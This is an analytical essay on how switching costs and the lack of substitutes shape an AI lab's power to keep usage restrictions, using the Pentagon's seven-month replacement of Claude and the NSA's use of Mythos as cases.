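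| Years the customer looks ahead | Largest yearly loss it accepts, close rival (W = 90) | Largest yearly loss it accepts, distant rival (W = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 46 |
| 10 | 13 | 43 |

With the distant rival, the customer accepts a restriction that costs it 25 a year however far ahead it looks, because the lab's advantage of 40 a year outweighs the restriction even without switching costs. With the close rival, it accepts the restriction for two years at most. Lock-in therefore gives a lab power over terms for a limited time, while being hard to replace gives it that power until a rival catches up.

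A short-sighted customer can stay locked in for much longer than two years. The restriction leaves the customer 15 a year worse off than if it had already moved to the close rival. If its managers look only at the next annual budget, they will compare that 15 with a switching cost of 30 and stay. They will make the same choice each year, and after ten years the customer will have lost 150 to avoid spending 30.

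An emergency shortens the customer's horizon further. With a horizon of six months, the same customer would tolerate losses at a rate of 70 a year, because it would have little time to recover the cost of switching. A lab's power over a military customer may therefore peak during a war, when the customer would also resent it most.

The best alternative may even be an old copy of the lab's own model. If the Pentagon can keep using a version of Claude Gov that it already has, it gets a value for W without switching. A lab that threatens to withhold its next model is then threatening to withhold only the improvement over the old one. That improvement may be small in the first month and large after two years of fast progress.

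### What holding firm costs the lab

The customer's choice is only half of the problem, because the lab has to want to keep the restriction. Let E be the value the lab places on keeping it over the whole period, and let P be any penalty the customer can impose beyond taking its business away. If the customer will leave unless the lab gives in, the lab should hold firm only when:

E > (yearly profit × T) + P

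If the profit is 20 a year for three years and there is no penalty, E has to be above 60. If the customer can also impose a penalty of 200, E has to be above 260. If the lab expects the courts to strike down three in four such penalties, it should count the penalty as 50 instead of 200, and E has to be above 110.

E is hard to quantify because much of it isn't money. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic had reasons to sound principled in a lawsuit, but it had also let the deadline pass knowing what Hegseth had threatened. Giving in can also lead staff to leave. Ma reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March and said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they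 got".

E also depends on whether the lab's refusal would prevent the forbidden use. If a rival would soon allow it, refusing protects the lab's conscience and reputation but changes little else. Refusing may stop the use if no rival can support it, so a lab with no close rival has more power over its customer and more reason to use that power.

Integration can raise the switching cost S, the lab's profit and the penalty P together, so it can push the outcome in opposite directions. Suppose a restriction costs a customer 15 a year, the lab's advantage is worth 10 a year to the customer, and both sides look three years ahead. While the customer is only trying out the model, S is 6, the lab's profit is 5 a year and there is no penalty. The customer will accept a loss of up to 12 a year, which is the advantage of 10 plus S spread over three years, so it would leave rather than accept the restriction.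 The lab would lose only 15 in profit over the three years if the customer left.

After two years of integration, S is 30 and the lab's profit is 20 a year. The customer will now accept a loss of 20 a year rather than leave. If leaving is its only threat, the lab can keep its restriction without losing anything. But suppose the customer is a government that can impose a penalty of 200 and go on using the model. The lab should now keep the restriction only if E is above 200, when 15 was enough before. Integration has therefore strengthened the lab against an ordinary company but weakened it against a government. Which effect is larger in a given case depends on the sizes of S, W and P, so it can't be determined from theory alone.

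### Spending power on price

A lab can use its power over a customer to raise prices or to defend its terms, but doing more of one leaves less room for the other. With the distant rival and a three-year horizon, the customer will put up with a loss of up to 50 a year. The restriction uses up 25 of that. If the lab then raises its price by 25 a year, any further restriction will drive the customer away. A lab under pressure from investors may find the price rise more tempting than the restriction.

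A lab can also make the opposite trade and pay a customer to accept its terms. With the close rival, the customer leaves because its loss of 25 a year exceeds the limit of 20. If the lab cuts its price by 5 a year, the customer is willing to stay. The lab gives up 15 over three years but keeps its restriction and a profit of 45. To justify keeping the restriction, the lab now has to value it at only 15, instead of 60 without the price cut. A lab that cares about its terms but can't afford to lose customers should consider charging less for the restricted version.

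This reasoning, taken to its limit, implies that bargaining power doesn't affect whether a restriction survives. Williamson recalls Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, two sides would reach the efficient result whichever of them initially held the legal right. The restriction in the example costs the customer 75 over three years. If the lab values it at 100, it should be able to pay the customer enough to accept it. If the lab values it at 50, the customer should be able to pay the lab to drop it. Switching costs would then affect only how much one side pays the other.

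Coase used the assumption of free bargaining to warn how absurd it is, and the Pentagon dispute illustrates why. Anthropic was not offering to sell permission for mass surveillance at any price, and the Pentagon objected to a company having any say at all, not to the price.

### The value of control

On 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (ClickOrlando, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, 2026). If R measures only the uses a customer loses, R was close to zero by Parnell's account. The Pentagon should then have accepted the bans even from a lab that was easy to replace, but it threatened to end the contract.

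One explanation is that the Pentagon wanted the forbidden uses more than it admitted. Anthropic replied that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing them, which is odd if the Pentagon had no interest in them. But the two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell called it illegal, while Anthropic was worried about bulk analysis of data that the government may lawfully hold.

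The Pentagon could also have wanted to avoid ruling out future uses. A department with no plan for an autonomous weapon today may want one in five years if an enemy builds one first. Michael's remark about not being able to list every exception fits this explanation well.

The Pentagon also objected to the idea that a vendor should set limits on it. Parnell wrote that it would "not let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Salcedo reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (2026). Michael made a more reasoned case to Breaking Defense, arguing that the country already had surveillance laws that had been "run through the democratic process". Many people who dislike the Pentagon's conduct in this dispute would still prefer that elected officials, not company executives, decide what an army may do. For a customer that thinks this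 way, the restriction is a drawback even if it never blocks a request.

R therefore has at least two parts. If the customer's yearly loss of 25 consists of 5 for lost uses and 20 for lost control, a lab that offers exceptions for particular uses can reduce only the 5. It may even increase the 20 if the customer has to ask for each exception. This may be why Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions by phone did not help.

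The value of control probably rises with integration, but the simple model treats R as fixed. Suppose integration raises the switching cost S from 6 to 30, so the customer will tolerate an extra loss of 8 a year over three years. If integration also raises the value of control from 2 to 20 a year, the customer's annual loss grows by 18, which is more than the extra 8 it will tolerate, so it is more likely to leave even though it has become more dependent on the lab.

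Michael's stated fear does not quite match the remedy the Pentagon demanded. An "all lawful uses" clause would not stop software from failing during a raid, or a model from refusing a request because of its training. A second supplier would help with both problems, and Michael wanted that too. He said "I need redundancy" on the podcast when explaining why he wanted every lab on the same terms. The clause deals with who has the authority to set limits, which suggests that the Pentagon valued authority for its own sake as well as for reliability.

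Nobody can directly observe how much a customer values control, so when one gives up a better model, it is too easy to say that it must have valued control very highly. Williamson recalls that transaction costs once earned a "well deserved bad name" among economists because some such cost could explain any outcome after the fact. In this case, at least some evidence that the Pentagon valued control dates from before the break. It was pressing other labs for the same clause, and Hegseth had ordered the clause into every AI contract seven weeks before acting against Anthropic. The switching cost is easier to check, because the people who do the work of moving can record how long it takes.

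## How long it takes to replace an embedded model

The simple bargaining model assumes the customer knows the switching cost in advance. Most customers learn it only by switching, and few publish it. But there is evidence in marketplace records of which models customers pay for, software developers' dated records of their changes, and journalists' close coverage of the Pentagon's replacement of Claude.

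### How often customers change models

Leaving a model is easiest on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach models from almost every lab through one connection and switch between them by changing one name in their code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter's weekly figures to measure how quickly models lose their share of revenue there. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the median frontier model had lost half its share, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Programmers switched fastest, while the leading models for translation lost no share.

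If every customer could leave this easily, a lab would have only a few months to defend an unpopular restriction once a better rival appeared. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be free to switch. Zhang and colleagues note that their data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and they expect companies that have tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly.

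Even on OpenRouter, customers may move new work more readily than old. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the files private, handled about 80% of the traffic, although open models cost much less and performed nearly as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US labs handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The later figure excludes other companies' closed models, so the two are not strictly comparable. The four labs' total usage was still rising, which suggests much of their loss in share came from new work going elsewhere.

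Many firms try several models without depending on more than one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model, which looks more like experimenting than keeping a working backup. These shares also include any firm that used two models from the same lab.

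An experiment still helps a customer in a dispute over terms because it shows whether a rival can do the job, but the customer then has to move the other 90%.

### What happens when a lab retires a model

Labs regularly shut down old models, and every customer still using one has to replace or remove it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used these shutdowns to study what customers switch to. He searched the code-sharing site GitHub for code changes that removed retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and matched 5,139 of these changes to official announcements. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand so he could correct for false matches.

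Of the changes that named a new model, only 8% switched to a different provider. About 70% stayed with the lab that had just retired the old model, and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

Strong lock-in is one possible explanation for why only 8% left, since customers have to do some work at a shutdown anyway and leaving then takes less extra effort than usual. But a lab's newer model is also often the easiest replacement, and a satisfied customer has no reason to look further. Many of the customers who wanted to leave had probably already gone. On OpenRouter, a typical model has about a fortieth of its peak share left by the time its developer announces its retirement, so Kim may have been looking mostly at the customers least inclined to move. His figure shows how few customers leave when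 inconvenience is their only reason, and he didn't study customers who objected to a lab's rules.

The amount of work depends heavily on what the customer has built. The table gives Kim's medians for changes made because of a retirement.

| How the application used the model | Share of applications | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (prompts) only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
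| Agents that call other software | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| A model given extra training on the customer's data | 2% | 14 | 693 |

An agent application needed about ten times as many new lines of code as one that only used prompts. A customer that had given the old model extra training had to repeat that training on the new one. Six lines of code may take a minute to write, but the line count doesn't include the time people spend checking whether the new model works.

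### Testing takes longer than rewriting

Verint, which sells software to call centers, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month across six regions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Verint employees, describes how the company chose a successor. Many candidates failed Verint's internal review before anyone tested their answers, because of bias, licensing, hosting costs or rules about where data may be kept. Two of the remaining models could not reliably produce answers in the format Verint's software expected. Others were too slow, or couldn't be shown to answer better than the old model. Three people graded a sample of answers by hand to find out how far the company could trust its automatic tests.

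Casey and colleagues tried rewriting the prompt for one of the new models, both by hand and with two automatic tools, but found no version clearly better than the one written for Claude. Verint moved most of the system to a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and the rest to one from Amazon. Anthropic's newer model had scored best on correctness, but Verint gave more weight to its higher price and its unavailability in several regions.

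Smaller firms can struggle more with prompts. Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database searches, built its product on a 2023 OpenAI model and averages 33 model calls per user question. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed 98% of its tests on one newer model and 97.3% on another. The few failures mattered because a misread column name can ruin an answer, and some outputs crashed the program that had to read them. The first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks once Tursio had a routine for rewriting its prompts and 110 questions to test them on.

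Tursio's experience suggests that each time a lab forces its customers to change models, they get better at leaving. Kim found weaker support for this. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the typical repair came 45 days after the first shutdown and 22 days after later ones. But the projects were no more likely to act before a later shutdown than before the first. Only about 3% of the changes Kim studied were in code that already had a layer for swapping models.

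Companies with more at stake sometimes prepare for losing a model vendor. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single model vendor "for any portion of our work". Lockheed had a strong incentive to reassure its largest customer, but a false claim would have been easy to expose within months.

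### Cloud platforms are harder to leave

Fewer than 1% of business customers change cloud provider each year, according to the UK competition authority's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (CMA, 2025). Large customers often use more than one cloud but usually keep most of their spending with one provider.

The CMA found several reasons why few customers switch cloud providers. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. Their services have different features and connections, so software written for one cloud may need rewriting for another, and staff may lack the skills to use the new one. Many customers had concluded that moving would cost more than it was worth. These customers are locked in, though a low switching rate alone wouldn't prove it, because satisfied customers also stay.

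Oracle told the inquiry that the law may also prevent public agencies from taking a short-term loss on switching in return for a long-term gain (CMA, *Appendix K Public sector procurement*). Oracle competes with the largest cloud providers and would benefit if agencies switched more. If it is right, such an agency has to behave like the short-sighted customer in the bargaining model and stay with its current provider every year.

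The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider special regulation for Microsoft and Amazon. The CMA later accepted voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU instead passed the Data Act, which limits cloud providers' switching charges to their own costs and bans those charges, including egress fees, from 12 January 2027. Neither approach covers the cost of rewriting software or retraining staff.

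Lock-in to a cloud does not necessarily help an AI lab. A bank that cannot leave Amazon's cloud can still replace Claude with another model offered there. The platform owner can benefit when a lab's customer switches, as Verint's choice of an Amazon model shows. A lab benefits from customers' difficulty in leaving a platform only if its rivals' models are unavailable there, as Anthropic's rivals' models were on the Pentagon's classified networks at the start of 2026.

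### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for classified work at the Pentagon. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Eleven days before the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, an official said it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle." Rob Enderle, a technology analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon officials threaten to blacklist Anthropic over its military chatbot policies* (2026), warned that replacing Claude in a hurry could endanger the systems connected to it.

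The main steps were:

- **27 February 2026:** Hegseth gives Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).
- **Early March:** The Pentagon starts testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 25 "power users", according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.
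- **17 March:** Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it will take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war. His estimate is in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- **Late May:** The tests are still running.
- **Late August:** The six months run out with Claude still in use.
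- **10 September:** Emil Michael says that about 90% of the classified work has moved and that the rest will follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported.
- **5 October:** The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.

Finding and installing a replacement for Claude could take three months or longer, according to an estimate from the news site Defense One cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). The US began its operations in Iran the day after Hegseth's order, so the Pentagon started removing Claude just as it needed the model most. The same article cites an early March interview in which Michael told CBS News that Claude was summarizing documents and helping to organize logistics. Capital Brief, citing The Washington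 Post, reported that Claude was also still part of Maven.

Other parts of the defense world moved away from Claude much faster. Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies were dropping it within days of the blacklisting. According to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in its version of Maven, citing the department's new guidance. The same order took effect in days or weeks in some places and in seven months in others. Much of the difference probably comes from how far each organization had built its work around Claude and whether it was fighting a war at the time.

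### Why the model was the quick part

Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American, which quoted a source close to Palantir as saying, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Palantir had built Maven so that a model was one component among many. Most of the seven months was spent on everything around the model.

Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now a researcher at Georgetown University, called software changes at the department "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months. If its rivals had needed that long, starting in February 2026, the Pentagon would have waited until August 2027 for a replacement.

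They evidently didn't. SiliconANGLE reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI were already negotiating for access to classified networks in mid-February, so some of the preparation may have come before the break. But the Pentagon also decides how fast its reviews go. If a lab counts on security approval to keep rivals out, its customer can speed up that approval, and will want to once the two fall out.

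The Pentagon then had to remove Claude from each workflow separately and check that the new model worked in its place. Testing with the 25 power users alone lasted at least eleven weeks. Scientific American noted that power users had the most to lose, because they had customized their workflows the most and knew best where Claude tended to make mistakes.

An analyst who has used Claude for a year knows which of its answers to check twice, but that knowledge is specific to Claude, and the new model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the replacement's. Records of when the new software was installed don't show this risk.

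Replacing Claude could have been much harder. Kahn says that Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon, and that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Kim's figures suggest how much that difference matters, at least for small software projects. A military that had handed whole planning processes to Claude agents would have had far more to rebuild, so the seven months may be a poor guide to how long the next replacement will take.

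### Conflicting accounts of the finish

Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about when the most important work moved off Claude. On 10 September, Michael said that everything involving Maven or Palantir had moved "months ago". *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that several sources told the BBC Claude was in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. The work the BBC described, sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, sounds much like Maven.

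Both accounts could be partly true. Michael may have counted Maven as moved once the new models were running in it, while some users kept choosing Claude. The sources may also have been describing a different system, in the 10% that Michael said was left. He did not explain what the 90% was a percentage of. If it was the number of systems, the remaining tenth could easily have included the most used or the hardest to move.

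Michael had led the failed negotiations and was waiting for the D.C. Circuit to rule on the designation, so a quick and painless exit suited him. The BBC's sources were unnamed, so we can't judge their motives. One of them, a former defense official, said that removing such deeply embedded tools would be painful. Their account is more convincing on whether anyone was still using Claude in late September, because several people gave it and Michael himself had said that the move was unfinished.

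The claims about performance are harder to check. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir was responsible for Maven, so admitting trouble would have meant admitting a problem with its own product. Sankar also said in the interview that the freedom to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, and a smooth replacement at the Pentagon helps advertise that freedom.

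Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon lost nothing. The users were probably comparing their new models with an old Claude, because Claude Gov doesn't improve after delivery and Anthropic had little prospect of getting a new version approved while the Pentagon was removing Claude. A fair test would compare the new models with the best Claude the Pentagon could have had by September.

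One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. A better model on the same platform would have had the same limits.

Neither Michael nor Sankar gave error rates or compared how long the same tasks took before and after the change. Without such figures, outsiders couldn't tell a small loss from a serious one. A slightly worse summary of an intelligence report might never be traced to the model that wrote it.

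### Amodei's offers to help with the move

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change vendors, which is the opposite of hold-up. A company trying to exploit its customer's dependence could have withheld its engineers, refused to explain how its model fitted into other systems, or demanded better terms for each further month of service.

Anthropic had only limited use of this power because it could not switch off the deployed copies and was under orders to keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out. It could still have made the move slower and more expensive by doing only what the order required. In the bargaining model, its offer to help lowered the switching cost, S, which in turn lowered the largest restriction the Pentagon would accept rather than leave.

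Offering to keep Claude running until a replacement was ready also had advantages for Anthropic. It was the best available answer to the Pentagon's fear of a sudden cutoff, and Anthropic could point to it in court or with other customers who might wonder how it would treat them in a dispute. A lab that says it limits its model to prevent harm could also hardly justify putting soldiers at risk to win an argument about those limits.

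A lab with safety terms can use a customer's dependence most forcefully by threatening sudden disruption, but where lives depend on the system, carrying out the threat could do more harm than the use the lab wants to prevent. A less scrupulous commercial supplier might make the threat anyway, but a lab that would not has only the ordinary inconvenience of switching as leverage. Anthropic offered to help reduce even that. It isn't clear how much of the help the Pentagon accepted, so the offer's effect on the timetable is unknown.

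### What seven months were worth

The BBC's report came 220 days, or a little over seven months, after Hegseth's order. That is a reasonable estimate of how much longer the Pentagon used Anthropic's model because it was integrated. The estimate is probably high, since a less integrated supplier would also have lasted a few weeks, and the war gave the Pentagon a reason to delay any change. A California court's injunction against the government in March may also have affected the pace, though it did not stop the replacement.

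The seven months did not preserve Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon kept Claude as long as it needed to, then replaced it with models from companies that had accepted "all lawful uses" language. Anthropic's two bans presumably still applied to Claude in the meantime, but only formally.

The seven-month delay also makes switching look harder for the Pentagon than it was, because the old model kept working while the department prepared the new ones. Switching required testing, reviews, rebuilding and retraining, but the department never went without a model. Suppose that work was as much of a burden as losing Claude's benefits for half a year. If Claude was worth 100 a year, the switching cost S was 50. For a department looking five years ahead, avoiding that cost would justify accepting a loss of 10 a year from a restriction, plus whatever Claude's lead over its rivals was worth. The Pentagon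 placed a higher value than that on deciding for itself how to use the model.

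## When the customer has no substitute: the NSA and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Axios reported from two sources that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. The NSA, which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, belongs to the Defense Department, so the supply-chain-risk designation should have kept Anthropic's products out. One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using Mythos too.

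Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 40 organizations under Project Glasswing, a program meant to let them secure their systems first. It named only 12 of them, and the NSA was reportedly among the others. Reuters could not immediately verify Axios's report that the agency was using Mythos (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). By August, though, current and former officials were describing the NSA's use in some detail to The New York Times, whose article ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

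### Why no other model would do

Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, quoted a US official on a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. Mythos found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding a flaw quickly doesn't mean Mythos could exploit it as quickly. Finding flaws is still valuable to an agency that has to patch them before someone else breaks in. Senior NSA officials argued that the work would be far harder without Mythos.

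That alone would not have made Mythos irreplaceable if the NSA could have used a rival that was nearly as good. According to reports from May 2026, a shortage of chips kept the latest rival models from OpenAI out of reach:

1. The government's classified networks lacked Nvidia's newest chips, the processors that run many large AI models.
2. The latest versions of ChatGPT needed those chips.
3. Mythos could run on the previous generation, which the networks had.

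A company with ordinary data could have rented newer chips from a cloud provider the same day. A classified network is closed to the outside, so the government has to buy, install and approve the hardware. Anthropic's strong position therefore came partly from its customer's old equipment.

This explanation accounts for OpenAI but not for Google or xAI, whose models were presumably weaker at this kind of work. It also has to fit with Emil Michael's remark in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT. Those versions may have been new to Maven without being OpenAI's latest, or the chips may have arrived over the summer. Having the best model also matters less for summarizing reports than for finding flaws in a network, because a slightly older model can summarize well enough, but any flaw it misses goes unfixed.

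Waiting was also risky. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One recently departed official told The New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The phrase is exaggerated, but the fear was reasonable, since US experts thought China was perhaps six months behind, or less.

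The NSA can hardly have been locked in to Mythos by April, because it had only just received the model and had not spent a year building on it, as the Pentagon had with Claude. It may have been used to working with Anthropic, since Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic."

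In the bargaining model, suppose again that the lab's model is worth 100 a year and the customer looks three years ahead. The best rival this customer can run is worth only 20, and switching would cost 3. The customer will then accept a restriction that costs it up to 81 a year, which is the 80 in annual value it would lose by switching plus the switching cost spread over three years. The deeply integrated customer in the earlier example, with a rival worth 90 and a switching cost of 30, would accept a restriction costing at most 20 a year. But if new chips raise the value of the NSA-like customer's best rival to 90, its limit falls from 81 to 11. A lab that is irreplaceable but barely integrated can therefore lose nearly all its power over terms as soon as a substitute arrives.

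### The contract described in May

Reports in May described a contract for the NSA's use of Mythos that omitted the "any lawful use" language the Pentagon had demanded. It included a carve-out for Americans' data and involved approval by Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The government wanted to make it a model for agreements with other firms.

This was very close to what Hegseth had refused in February. His January order also covered the NSA, so the contract would have been an exception to it. That may explain why the White House was involved. Amodei had met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in April to discuss the government's use of Mythos, and both sides called the meeting productive.

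The carve-out overlaps with Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance. It matters more at the NSA than at most agencies, because collecting communications is the NSA's job. The May description does not mention autonomous weapons, but omitting the "any lawful use" clause at least left room for Anthropic's other limits.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the contract. In mid-August officials still described the NSA's use as "experimental". On 27 August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) said the agency had "gotten carveouts with the company", which could mean contract terms or exemptions from the Pentagon's ban. Neither report mentioned a signed agreement. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not say which models the agency was using.

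Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the designation, which has kept it in force. Anthropic had therefore gained a customer inside the department that was blacklisting it, but there is no public evidence that it had secured lasting terms.

### What Anthropic gave in return

In early June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, which relayed the story, they were helping the agency use Mythos and customize it for specialized applications. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations.

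Accounts differ on how far the offensive work had gone. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described it as already under way. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* was more cautious, reporting that the NSA had first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had now begun to explore offensive operations. The New York Times later described tests of whether Mythos could get into well-protected foreign networks, which fits TechRepublic's account better.

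Anthropic did not have to abandon either of its two bans to help the NSA. Its military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations in January, before the break with the Pentagon. It gave the NSA scarce engineers' time and help adapting Mythos, a model whose offensive abilities it had called too dangerous for wider release. That help is consistent with the warning if Anthropic's worry was about who has the model. It is harder to reconcile with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had presented as a way to strengthen defenses.

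The engineers might also notice forbidden uses, as OpenAI's cleared staff are meant to do at the Pentagon, though the same secrecy rules could limit what they report.

Customizing Mythos also makes it harder to replace. If the engineers' work raised the switching cost in the last example from 3 to 30, the customer's limit after the new chips arrived would be 20 a year instead of 11. A lab that is briefly irreplaceable can build lock-in during that time, whether or not it sends its engineers for that reason.

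### How the government tried to end its dependence

The shortage gave Anthropic leverage, but it also gave the government a reason to spend money on ending the shortage. The government requested $9 billion for chips and hoped for a deal with OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. New chips would not shut Anthropic out and might run its later models better, but Anthropic would no longer be the only lab whose best model the NSA could use.

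A deal between the NSA and OpenAI could have strengthened or weakened Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms. If OpenAI got the same carve-out as Anthropic, the NSA could not escape the limit by switching labs. But if OpenAI accepted broader use, as it had in its February agreement with the Pentagon, the NSA could avoid Anthropic's terms by using OpenAI's models instead.

In June a national security directive required intelligence and defense agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and encouraged the government to buy from a diverse group of suppliers. These aims conflict when one lab is clearly ahead, because the quickest way to get the best model is to depend on that lab. The NSA soon experienced the risk of such dependence when an export order that month cut some of its analysts off from Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer version, for reasons unrelated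 to Anthropic's usage terms. By the end of June the government had let Anthropic restore access for selected organizations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

"We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. By then, Defense One reported, OpenAI and other developers had models with capabilities similar to Mythos's. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. He did not say whether the model was running on a classified network, where the chip shortage would matter. If it was, the next substitute may take only days to deploy once its supplier is approved and the hardware is in place.

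Michael drew the same conclusion from the Claude episode. He told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any single supplier might fall behind. Even a lab that never has a dispute with its customer should therefore expect the customer to look for a second supplier.

### The two cases compared

The Pentagon found alternatives to Claude much more easily. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Scientific American reported. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on such networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

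| | The Pentagon and Claude | The NSA and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute** | Close rivals, ready after months of testing and approval | None as good that could run on its classified networks in May |
| **Time pressure** | High because of the war in Iran, but the old model kept working during the move | High, because rivals abroad might soon have similar tools |
| **Terms** | Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses"; Anthropic refused | Contract described without "any lawful use", with a carve-out for Americans' data |
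| **Outcome** | Claude gone by October | Mythos still in experimental use in August; no signed contract reported |

The table fits the view that whether a customer has a substitute matters more than how deeply it has integrated the model. The Pentagon had built far more around Claude than the NSA can have built around Mythos, yet Anthropic's terms fared better at the NSA. But the two cases differed in other ways that could have produced the same result.

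Hegseth and Michael ran the Pentagon's side of the dispute, while Wiles and Bessent talked to Anthropic about Mythos. "There's progress with the White House," an administration official told Axios in April, but none with the Pentagon. In May, Michael told a Times reporter that Anthropic could do nothing to regain the department's favor. If Michael had been negotiating the NSA contract, a lack of chips might not have changed his mind.

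The NSA's uses also differed from the Pentagon's. Anthropic's bans hardly affect a team looking for flaws in military networks, so the NSA gave up little in that work by accepting them. The Pentagon wanted one rule for everything from logistics to targeting. In the bargaining model, the restriction R was probably smaller for the NSA, and a customer may accept a small R even when it has a good substitute. This is the strongest rival explanation, though the carve-out for Americans' data would still restrict an agency like the NSA.

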